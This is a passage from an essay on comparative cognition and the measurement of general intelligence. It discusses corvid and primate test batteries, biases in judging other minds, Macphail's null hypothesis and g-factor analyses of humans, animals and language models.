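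The paper's title suggests a closer match between ravens and apes than its statistics support. The main analysis found clear differences between the species. Pika and colleagues also describe the variation in these differences across kinds of task as significant, although its p-value was 0.059, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The ravens' weakness on spatial tasks is better supported, because the confidence intervals for the apes' extra advantage on those tasks exclude zero. A separate analysis found no significant difference on a few tasks, including social learning, but with only eight ravens it could easily have missed one. Pika and colleagues decline to generalise from their eight birds to ravens as a whole.

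The battery may also be poor at telling species apart. When researchers tested macaques and baboons in 2012, these monkeys, which people usually rank well below apes, scored much as apes did. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that both did better than chance on all four spatial tasks. A raven that matches a chimpanzee on this battery may therefore be only as intelligent as a macaque. That would still be remarkable for an animal that was supposed to act on instinct, and no obvious instinct explains how ravens compare and add up pieces of dog treat.

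### Crows and coloured squares

Much of the earlier evidence for intelligence in the crow family came from each species' speciality. Researchers studied tool use in New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, and memory for hidden food in scrub jays, which store it. Sceptics replied that these could be separate adaptations. If so, a crow's skill with tools would be like a bee's skill at building a hive, an ability that evolved for one task.

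Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, tested two carrion crows on a task that has no obvious counterpart in a crow's life. In each trial, a crow saw between two and five coloured squares on a screen. The squares disappeared for a moment and came back with one colour changed, and the crow had to peck the changed square. After about ten months of training, the crows did an average of 681 trials a day for ten days.

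| Squares on the screen | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crow correct | 94% | 82% | 74% | 56% |
| Second crow correct | 95% | 82% | 78% | 57% |

Balakhonov and Rose concluded that crows can hold about four items in mind, as monkeys did on a nearly identical task and as people typically do. With four squares on the screen, they measured a capacity of 3.1 items. Both birds were right close to 75% of the time, the score a crow would get if it remembered three of the squares and missed any change to the fourth.

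Two crows are enough to show that a crow can do this, but not that the ability is normal for crows. The estimate also depends on the method, since other experiments have put the capacity of rhesus monkeys at two items instead of four. Memory for a few items is also only one ability. People who can hold more items tend to reason better, but the same need not be true across species, and some researchers doubt that these tests measure a separate limit on memory. The result weakens the claim that crows are clever only at their specialities, but it does not show how many other things they can do.

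*Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026), a review of 47 papers on corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, helps explain why Pika's ravens could be so young. One well-studied skill is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget divided its development in children into six stages. Ravens reach the sixth stage, where they can work out where an object is after somebody moved it while it was hidden, at about 110 days, just before the age at which Pika and colleagues first tested theirs. Corvids, parrots and primates also go through the stages in a similar order and make the same mistake on the way. They look for an object where they found it before, even though they have just seen someone hide it elsewhere.

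There is good evidence that some birds are intelligent, but it is narrow and does not extend to birds in general. In the same review, the typical study had 12 subjects, and nearly three quarters of the studies took place in captivity. The papers covered only 16 of the 139 species of corvid, and 45% of them were about common ravens. Corvids are themselves a small part of the bird world, and pigeons have managed only one or two items in memory experiments.

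### How far the analogy goes

The history of how bird intelligence was judged appeals to people who suspect that measures of generality favour creatures like us. They argue that measuring generality with a list of mammalian tasks repeats Edinger's mistake.

| Step | Edinger on birds | A mammal-based measure of generality |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a known case | Mammals behave flexibly and have a neocortex | Mammals are versatile and cope with certain tasks |
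| Make it a requirement | Flexible behaviour needs a neocortex | A versatile mind must cope with those tasks |
| Examine another mind | Birds have no neocortex | This agent fails many of those tasks |
| Conclude | Birds act on instinct | This agent is narrow |

It is reasonable to start from mammals, whose minds we know best. Edinger's main mistake was to treat one of their features as a requirement for intelligence. All mammals inherited the neocortex from a common ancestor, as they did hair, so finding either in every intelligent mammal shows very little about whether intelligence needs it. Similarly, mammals feed, find shelter and raise young because they are animals, and it doesn't follow that every versatile mind must do so.

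Edinger mistook most of the bird pallium for basal ganglia. Someone who tests intelligence with tasks can make a similar mistake by attributing a failure to a lack of ability when it has another cause.

Edinger, however, drew conclusions about behaviour from anatomy, whereas a task set tests behaviour directly. A task set is much better evidence of generality than a slice of brain, because what an agent can do is much closer to generality than the arrangement of its nerve cells. If generality just is breadth of performance, as Dhar and colleagues believe, then an agent that fails many kinds of task is less general by definition. But a task set is direct evidence only about the tasks in it. Someone who concludes that an agent is narrow in general is guessing about all the other tasks, much as Edinger was guessing about behaviour.

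The difference also makes a biased task set harder to detect than Edinger's error. Anyone who watched a crow solve a new problem had evidence against Edinger that did not depend on his account of bird anatomy. To show that a list of tasks is too narrow, however, a critic has to find other tasks at which the agent succeeds and then argue that they should count, which defenders of the list can always dispute.

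The change in birds' reputation fits the analogy poorly, because researchers were able to recognise birds' intelligence by mammalian standards. Ravens did well on a test battery for apes and children, crows on a memory test for monkeys, and several species on tests of Piaget's stages of infancy. If someone had given ravens such tests in 1908, Edinger's theory might not have lasted long. The history of birds is therefore mainly a warning against judging intelligence from brain anatomy without testing what an animal can do. It is weaker evidence that mammal-based tests are unfair.

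Still, some birds benefited more from those tests than others. Crows and parrots earned the nickname "feathered apes" by doing well at things apes do well. Clark's nutcracker, another corvid, can remember around 10,000 places where it has stored food. The spatial memory task in the primate battery has three cups, so a nutcracker could score no higher on it than an animal that can remember two hiding places, and a bird whose talents were all of this sort would still seem unintelligent.

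### What a failed test shows

Parrots have also been called "feathered apes", but the four species that took the primate battery performed at chance on most of its tasks. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that parrots in other studies had passed some of the same kinds of task before they were fully grown, including tracking an object that moves while hidden. It suggests that parrots find it hard to resist touching a cup when they have to choose with their beaks. With only two cups, a parrot that picks at random also gets the food half the time, so it has little reason to try harder. The birds' familiarity with the people involved may have mattered too. The ravens were tested by two people who had raised them by hand, whereas the parrots worked with ten people they knew, none of whom had raised them, and four assistants they did not know.

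The ravens' low scores on the spatial tasks are puzzling too, because ravens are acrobatic fliers that depend on finding food they have hidden. Pika and colleagues suspect that the birds saw the experimenter as a rival for the food. The experimenter's role also affects chimpanzees, which are better at finding hidden food when the experimenter competes with them than when the experimenter tries to help. Ravens start to follow another raven's gaze at about eight weeks old but a human's only at about 15 weeks, so a researcher who tested them only with people would have concluded that the skill develops seven weeks later than it does.

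An animal's success on a test is harder to explain away than a failure. The animal might be following the experimenter's eyes to the right cup, but a good experimenter can block such cues. An animal that still chooses correctly far more often than chance must have some way of solving the problem, though Pika and colleagues warn that ravens and apes may solve the same task by different mental processes.

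Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a parrot is as likely as not to have some ability. If it does, it passes the test only 40% of the time, because of the beak, the strangers and so on. If it doesn't, it passes 5% of the time by luck. The probability that it has the ability is then

$$\text{after a pass: } \frac{0.40}{0.40+0.05}\approx 0.89 \qquad \text{after a failure: } \frac{0.60}{0.60+0.95}\approx 0.39$$

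A pass would make it nearly certain that the bird has the ability, but a failure would lower the probability only from 50% to 39%. For a child who would pass 95% of the time with the ability and 5% of the time without it, a failure would lower the probability from 50% to 5%. The child's failure on the same test is much stronger evidence because the test suits the child better.

This matters for measuring generality because an examiner who calls an agent narrow is relying on its failures. A test battery designed for primates can show that ravens have at least a certain breadth of competence, but not that they have no more, or that parrots have less. Ranking two species by their scores is safe only if the test suits both about equally well, and few researchers can be confident of that when one species has hands and the other has a beak.

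Researchers can learn more from a failure by looking for its cause. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Jelbert and colleagues on 14 New Caledonian crows that had to find food in a new place after getting used to finding it in an old one. All 14 failed, apparently because they lost track of the human hand that moved the food. Many psychologists would have blamed poor self-control, since the task is a common test of it. But when Jelbert and colleagues trained one group of the crows to follow food in a moving hand and gave another group practice in self-control that involved no hands, only the first group improved.

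## Ways in which human standards distort judgments of other minds

The crows that lost track of a moving hand failed because the test suited people better than crows. People who judge other minds by human standards make at least three other errors. They may set only tasks that humans do well, insist on the human way of solving a task, or reject a test because humans did not come top.

### Four errors

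The choice of tasks can bias a comparison between humans and other minds. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* gives the example of hand-eye coordination, a human strength that played a large part in our evolution. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans can keep little in mind at once, do arithmetic slowly and soon forget what they have learned. A test of only these weaknesses would rank many programs above us, and would be as one-sided as a test of only our strengths.

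Even a well-chosen task can mislead if the conditions suit only one kind of body. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe Kate Allatt, whose locked-in syndrome left her conscious but almost completely paralysed. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until someone realised she could spell out words by blinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend giving every subject the same task but changing the interface, which is how the subject receives the task and gives its answers. To be fair, the interface must not give away part of the solution or hide part of the problem.

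*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) calls the error of insisting on the human method "mechanistic chauvinism". A language model, a program trained to predict text, can add if it has learned a general procedure for addition, even one that differs from the procedure people use. But a program that only looks up memorised sums will fail at any sum missing from its table. An agent's method therefore matters because it affects how the agent will cope with new problems, but it need not resemble ours. The anatomists who expected an intelligent bird to have a layered cortex made much the same mistake.

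Finally, people may reject a test because they dislike the result. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a trial of a test meant for any kind of subject, in which people and some simple learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces. The people did not clearly do better than the programs, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took as a sign that the test did not measure intelligence properly. They may well be right, because the patterns were simple and the exercises involved no social behaviour. But if researchers trust a test only when humans win, they cannot use it to find out whether humans are the most intelligent.

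A good objection to a test would hold equally well if humans had won. McDermott's complaint that Deep Blue is narrow meets this standard, since a person who could only play chess would also be narrow. Pigeons are a less clear case. They outperform people at some mental rotation problems, a type found in IQ tests. Delius, in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis*, plausibly attributes their success to an adaptation to the way birds live, but human strengths are adaptations too.

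### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines should make this distinction as routinely as researchers who study infants. Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, which can make them look as if they know nothing about gravity. But when experimenters show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

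Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between humans and machines fairer, with examples from image-recognition networks of the 2010s. One is to give the machine human limitations. Changes too small for people to see could make a network mistake a picture of a cat for one of a dog. When researchers made networks view pictures through a model of the human retina, fooling them took changes that people could see, and people who glimpsed the altered cat also took it for a dog.

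The reverse approach is to give people the machine's limitations. Some networks classified meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or armadillos, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. This is a modest result, since they could still have disagreed with the networks much of the time.

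The third way is to adapt the task to each subject. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to fall gradually when researchers tested them on patches selected for people, but it dropped just as sharply as people's when the patches were selected for networks.

Fair testing can also confirm a difference in ability. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, in case only his vocal tract was stopping him from speaking, but he still did not learn grammar. Similarly, the networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Neither human eyesight nor restricted labels could explain this gap, and ducklings can make similar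 judgments, so Firestone concludes that those networks lacked the ability.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Comparative psychologists use the term contextual variables for factors that can affect a test score without being part of intelligence, such as hunger, eyesight and having wings instead of hands. Macphail (1987) argued in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that these variables might explain every reported difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. In his view, no experiment had shown that a goldfish was less intelligent than a rat, or a pigeon less intelligent than a chimpanzee. He proposed assuming there were no differences until someone demonstrated one. He made an exception for humans, whose superiority he attributed to an innate device for learning language.

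One of Macphail's examples concerns disappointment. Rats running for 256 food pellets slowed down when the reward fell to 16, becoming slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to four did not slow down. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that goldfish, unlike rats, do not form expectations. Macphail replied that rats do not always react so strongly. For instance, when rats run for sugar water and it is made weaker, they do not become slower than rats that have only ever received the weaker kind. Bitterman later showed that goldfish learn which colour goes with which line, the kind of association he had thought expectations required.

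Macphail thought researchers could test explanations based on contextual variables by a method Bitterman had called systematic variation. If hunger might explain a failure, they would repeat the test at several levels of hunger. If one species fails every time and another succeeds at most levels, hunger is probably not the reason for the failure.

A calculation shows why varied tests are worth the trouble. The parrot imagined earlier, which would fail a test 60% of the time with some ability and 95% of the time without it, still had a 39% chance of having the ability after one failure. Five independent failures would lower that chance much further:

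$$\frac{0.60^5}{0.60^5+0.95^5}\approx 0.09$$

However, if a bird fails all five tests because its beak makes them awkward to perform, the failures are not independent, and together they may provide little more evidence than one failure would. Changing the test conditions makes it less likely that a single obstacle caused every failure.

Researchers can't vary everything, so *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) recommends first giving animals an easier task with the same basic requirements. It reports that four species of lemur can find food that they see moving from one hiding place to another, but not food that moves inside a container. They succeed with visible food, so poor eyesight or lack of appetite probably doesn't explain their failure. In another study, corvids that store food did better than corvids that don't at a spatial task, but no better at a task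 about colours. If the storers had simply been hungrier, they should have done better at both. Results like these are good evidence against Macphail's hypothesis in its strict form.

Defenders of the hypothesis could still suspect some other condition, since no two tests are identical. But their explanation becomes unfalsifiable if they never say which condition is to blame and what should happen when someone changes it. The explanation of the crows' failure was good because it predicted that practice at following hands would help. The suggestion that Nim might have learned grammar with a different kind of teaching makes no prediction until someone describes that teaching.

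Macphail wanted consistent reports of failure before he would accept that a species lacked an ability. Thomas, in the commentary *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, called this unfair, since failures are hard to publish, usually because contextual variables make them hard to interpret. Delius, another commentator on Macphail's article, accepted the null hypothesis as a working assumption but objected to treating it as established just because nobody had refuted it. He compared this to tobacco companies' argument that cigarettes were harmless.

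Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, defend part of Macphail's view. They find no differences in kind between the minds of nonhuman vertebrates, but they think species differ in how much allowance researchers must make for contextual variables. This is a large concession about generality, because an animal that can solve a problem only with the right reward, apparatus and experimenter is competent in fewer situations than one that solves it regardless.

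### An inflated picture of ourselves

An examiner who treats the animal fairly may still misjudge the humans it is compared with. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner calls the habit of comparing animals with an exaggerated idea of how well people typically perform "anthropofabulation". Psychologists have long relied on Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a sophisticated mental process when a simpler one would explain its behaviour. Buckner points out that this rule does not correct an inflated view of humans. He would add the philosopher David Hume's principle that if people and animals do the same thing, the same explanation should apply to both.

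The same habit affects judgments of machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against demanding near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips as errors of performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics scrutinise a machine's score but seldom ask how researchers selected and scored the humans. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a study in which people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received training and feedback, but the models had received neither. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

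Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers question a model's successes more readily than its failures. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something incidental may have caused it. For instance, models often seem worse at grammar when asked which of two sentences is correct than when judged by which sentence they assign a higher probability. The question tests a model's ability to answer questions about grammar in addition to its knowledge of grammar.

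Too little computation can have a similar effect. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few processing steps but correctly favoured "glow sticks" after more, much as a student may get a sum wrong in their head and then solve it on paper.

It is not always clear what counts as incidental. Early large language models matched people at analogies between strings of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version required counting, which those models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to this reply, and it may be right about analogy. But it is a weaker defence of the models' generality, because an agent that can solve these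 problems in only one alphabet has a narrower range than one that can solve them in any, whatever the reason.

### Reading human abilities into human-like output

People can also overestimate other minds by assuming that one humanlike ability implies others. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, a very small program written in 2003 scored relatively well on many IQ tests. A person with a good score can usually do much else, but the program's score was no evidence that it could do anything except answer such questions. This mistake, usually called anthropomorphism, is easy to make with language models because nearly everyone who has talked to us fluently has been a person, with a person's other abilities.

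Desmond and Haslam describe a similar mistake about animals in *What is intelligent life?*. Someone who learns that sea otters use tools may assume that they can also count, plan ahead and recognise themselves in a mirror. These abilities develop together in children, but that is no reason to expect otters to have all of them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the refusal to see an ability in another species because it does not look human. Both errors can rest on the assumption that abilities come in the combinations found in people. Someone who assumes this will overestimate a system that writes a fluent essay and underestimate one that makes a silly mistake.

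### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems will rarely have the human combination of abilities. They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it works, and strange to the extent that it does not. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and octopuses are more familiar than AI systems because, like us, they have to move around, find food and mate. A strange intelligence has uneven abilities by human standards. It may surpass every human at one task and make a mistake at another that hardly any human would make, even within the same subject.

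They apply this to image classifiers that can be fooled by small changes to an image. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people could not see, so mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle does not prove that a classifier understands nothing. People also make bizarre mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

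The comparison with illusions does show that one absurd mistake is poor evidence about everything else an agent can do. But the mistake is still evidence against the classifier's ability to recognise strawberries, even if it has a sensible explanation. Calling a system "strange" could also excuse any failure, as an unnamed contextual variable can, if the system's defenders described each failure as one more blind spot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by claiming only that a few errors settle little on their own, and they accept that chess programs are narrow. But they give no rule for how many failures, of how many kinds, would show that a system is narrow, and they would struggle to give one because they think every way of weighting tasks is arbitrary.

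Strangeness is also distinct from generality, since both strange and familiar minds can be narrow or broad. But strangeness changes how an examiner should test. Someone who sees a child do long division can safely assume that the child can count, but with a strange mind the examiner has to check both skills.

### Is intelligence only a label?

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue, more radically, that intelligence is a label for an assortment of traits that helped our ancestors survive, and that it exists only relative to human expectations. People apply the label when an animal or machine surprises them by solving a problem, and tend to withdraw it once they understand how the solution works. Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is visible only from the right angle to the sun and the raindrops.

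This describes much of what people say, including their change of mind about chess. But a theory of when people use a word does not show that the word refers to nothing outside them. *Portia* spiders plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. As Desmond and Haslam say, the spiders were doing this before anyone noticed. Researchers discovered a fact about spiders that would be true even if it had surprised nobody.

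Desmond and Haslam's example of ground squirrels is less clear. A squirrel that rubs itself with chewed rattlesnake skin to disguise its scent seems clever, and one that freezes in front of a car seems stupid, although both habits usually protect squirrels from predators. They conclude that the cleverness comes from the observer. But an experimenter could test whether squirrels give up either habit when it stops working, and the result would not depend on what the experimenter expected.

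Desmond and Haslam also call intelligence "primarily a synonym for humanness", which seems too strong. A program that forgot people's names and fell for optical illusions would be more human than one that didn't, but few people would call it more intelligent.

Their argument about how we group abilities is stronger. We use the single word "intelligence" for planning, counting, using tools and understanding others because these abilities go together in people, but other minds may have some without the rest. It would therefore be rash to assume that every species has a single quantity called intelligence. People have to choose which tasks to include in a measure of breadth, but an agent's success or failure at those tasks does not depend on their point of view.

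Millière and Rathkopf reply to this kind of worry with an idea from the philosopher Ali Boyle. They suggest that researchers use human abilities as a guide to what to look for first, but not as a condition for having a mind. As researchers learn how another system works, they can revise their concept of an ability, and may end up with categories that fit the system better than any human ones.

Macphail began with two features of human intelligence, that it applies to an enormous range of problems and that it depends on learning, and looked for them in other animals. Delius accused him of a double standard for counting language as a major difference in intelligence between humans and monkeys while seeing no such difference between parrots, which can learn words, and pigeons, which can't. Macphail told another critic that language greatly increases our general intellectual capacity, though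 he admitted that he did not know how. This is at least the right kind of answer, because it values language for what else it makes possible and not for being human. It is also testable, since his case for seeing no such difference between parrots and pigeons would be weaker if learning words made parrots better at unrelated problems.

The concept of temperature is an encouraging precedent for measuring intelligence, because it began with what feels hot or cold to human skin and now applies to things nobody could touch, such as stars. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that people built thermometers before they knew exactly what they were measuring. They could trust the instruments partly because thermometers containing mercury, alcohol or air gave broadly similar readings. There would be similar evidence for general intelligence if agents that do well on one kind of test tended to do well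 on very different ones.

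## Correlated abilities as evidence of general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others too. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, finding a correlation of 0.67 between students' scores in French and English. (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise in exact step, 0 means there is no such pattern, and a negative correlation means one score tends to fall as the other rises.) Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that researchers have since found overwhelmingly positive correlations across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

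Abilities did not have to be positively correlated. Time spent learning French can't be spent on arithmetic, so people who were better at one could easily have been worse at the other.

### Extracting a g factor

Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability, g, plus something peculiar to that test:

$$\text{score} = \lambda \times g + \text{something specific to the test}$$

With scores and g on a standard scale, λ is the correlation between the test and g, known as the test's loading. If the specific parts have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Here are some invented correlations for four tests:

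| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

To find the loading for vocabulary, multiply its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then divide by the correlation between those two:

$$\lambda^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

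Dividing the rest of the vocabulary row by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. Multiplying these loadings gives the correct values for the two correlations not yet used, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for arithmetic and memory and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for puzzles and memory. A single factor therefore fits this table perfectly.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread in people's scores) that g accounts for. The four squares average 0.575, so g explains 57.5% of the variance. In real tests on people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. Real tables never fit perfectly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that come closest and add more factors if one factor leaves too much unexplained.

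Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance. It does not separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so it gives higher figures, such as 67% for this table, and would give 25% even for four uncorrelated tests.

### Thomson's many small abilities

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, objected in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Vocabulary uses 81, arithmetic 64, puzzles 49 and memory 36. On average, vocabulary and arithmetic will then have about 52 abilities in common. If every ability contributes equally to a score, the correlation between the two tests is

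$$\frac{\text{abilities in common}}{\sqrt{81 \times 64}} \approx \frac{52}{72} \approx 0.72$$

The other five correlations also match the table. A factor analyst would find that g explains 57.5% of the variance in this population, although nobody in it has a general ability. A person with a high g score is only strong in many of the small abilities.

Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, which is the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that is supposed to cause it. Almost everyone accepts that the pattern exists, but they disagree about its cause. Another possible explanation, besides Thomson's, is that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well picks up facts that make further reading easier.

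The g factors from quite different batteries correlate above 0.95, and g predicts people's job performance and health. Defenders of a single capacity can cite these findings as evidence, but Thomson's account fits them too, because two large batteries would each draw on most of the small abilities, and so would most jobs.

Experiments could help show whether test scores depend on a single general capacity or on many small abilities, which correlations cannot settle. An intervention that raised a single general capacity should raise scores on every test, in proportion to each test's loading on the general factor, while one that improved only a few small abilities should leave some scores unchanged.

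The dispute extends to minds of every kind. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) use "realists" for people who think intelligence is one capacity that all minds have to some degree, and "pluralists" for those who think it is a collection of abilities that no single scale can measure. Desert ants, for instance, find their way home by tracking how far and in what direction they have walked, which suits a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. To a realist, ants and people solve the same problem in different ways. A pluralist replies that "finding a route" is an observer's description, and that the ant's problem differs from ours.

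Pluralism would count every living species as intelligent, as a test of survival would, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. But Spearman's correlations do little to support realism, because realism requires a capacity common to ants, people and machines, and his data came only from people.

### Mice, pheasants and other animals

Researchers look for g in another species by giving many individuals the same battery of tests. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which Matzel and colleagues tested mice on five learning tasks. Performance correlated positively across all five, and the first factor explained 38–43% of the variance. Mice with higher scores also tended to have better working memory, as people do. Most bird species tested gave similar results, although the song sparrow results required two factors. *General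 cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that the first factor usually explains 30% to 60% of the variance in animals, much the same as in humans.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed evidence of this kind in *The evolution of general intelligence* and concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. But they also concluded that researchers still have to show, especially in primates, that the g factor in these animals is general intelligence.

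The journal published 28 commentaries on the review. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina argued that the review contained several ideas of general intelligence that are not equivalent, so evidence for one need not support another. Another commentary made an objection similar to Thomson's, that a table of positive correlations is not evidence of general intelligence at all. Others argued that studies of how g evolved should include birds, or asked whether simple associative learning might explain scores on whole test batteries.

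Associative learning, rather than general intelligence, could plausibly explain why animals' scores on different tests correlate. An animal learns by association when it learns which cue comes with a reward, and it can learn many test tasks this way. A fast associative learner could therefore do well on tests that supposedly measure different abilities. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* found a single factor among pheasants that explained 36% of the variance, and attributed it to associative learning instead of general intelligence.

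Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argued in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that researchers can mislead themselves by going straight to factors and components. They instead collected 555 correlations between pairs of tests. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they called relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

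This may seem to contradict the studies in which one factor explained 30% to 60% of the variance, but the two results are compatible. If n tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first principal component explains this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

For five tests with a correlation of 0.185, the factor explains 35% of the variance, compared with 20% if the tests were uncorrelated. A factor can therefore explain a third of the variance even when an animal's score on one test explains only about 3% of the variance in another. Many of the studies also had fewer than 20 animals, and in such small groups large correlations can arise by chance.

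On the other hand, unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. A mouse may do well on Monday and badly on Tuesday because it is tired or not hungry. If half the variance in every test were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. The low average could therefore reflect unreliable tests as well as separate abilities. Poor reliability may also explain why the song sparrows were an exception.

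### Individuals and species

A g factor among mice concerns the differences between one mouse and another. It need not tell us anything about the differences between mice and monkeys. Imagine two species with three members each, all of whom take two tests:

| | Scores on test 1 | Scores on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Species B | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each species, the individual that does best on one test does worst on the other, so the correlation between the tests is −1. Across all six animals it is 0.81, because species B does better on both tests. A researcher who pooled the species would find a strong general factor that neither species has.

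For this reason, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested a group of tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, without comparing them to another species. Evidence from the primate test battery counts against a single general factor. *A Modular Mind?* reports that one factor could not explain the differences between species when researchers gave the battery to macaques and baboons. In a study by Herrmann and colleagues, one factor was also not enough to explain the differences among individual chimpanzees.

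Yudkowsky thinks that studying g is the wrong way to find out what makes humans so versatile. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane, he writes, should ask how birds stay up at all, not measure how well individual pigeons fly and extract a "Fly-Q" that predicts each one's speed and turning radius. He grants that g is some evidence for general intelligence, without which IQ would probably not exist. But he thinks the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is much stronger evidence, because the same species can both land a probe on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

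The pigeon comparison is a good one. All pigeons have wings, so having wings cannot explain why one pigeon flies better than another, and a factor analysis of pigeons would never reveal that wings matter. A study of differences between humans would likewise miss anything that all humans have and chimpanzees lack. But his positive evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the correlation rests on the only species that has done either of these things.

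### Common factors in AI models

AI researchers have applied the same methods to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or problems) in place of mental tests. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor common to all 12 of their tests, though they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence.

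Most newer studies also find one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one in data from Hugging Face's leaderboard, which published test results for thousands of freely available models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used data from the same company's leaderboard. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Krakauer gathered published results for 39 models, 19 of which had scores on all five of his main tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered six kinds of creative task.

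| Study | Models | Tests | Variance the first factor or component explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These figures are higher than the 40–60% typical of humans, but they don't show that AI models are more generally intelligent than people, because the samples mix small, old models with the best recent ones. A sample of people aged three to thirty would also produce a very strong g factor, since the adults would outscore the toddlers on every test.

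The tests may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the strong factor it found partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and recommends testing more basic and distinct abilities.

Researchers disagree about how many factors there are besides the dominant one. Zhu cites a 2026 study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight, and says the number depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data. In his own data, the standard rules kept only one factor. But when he left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest, three factors did slightly better than one. This result held for the best-fitting statistical methods but reversed for another type, so it is modest evidence that a single number leaves something out.

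### Ability, size or shared training data

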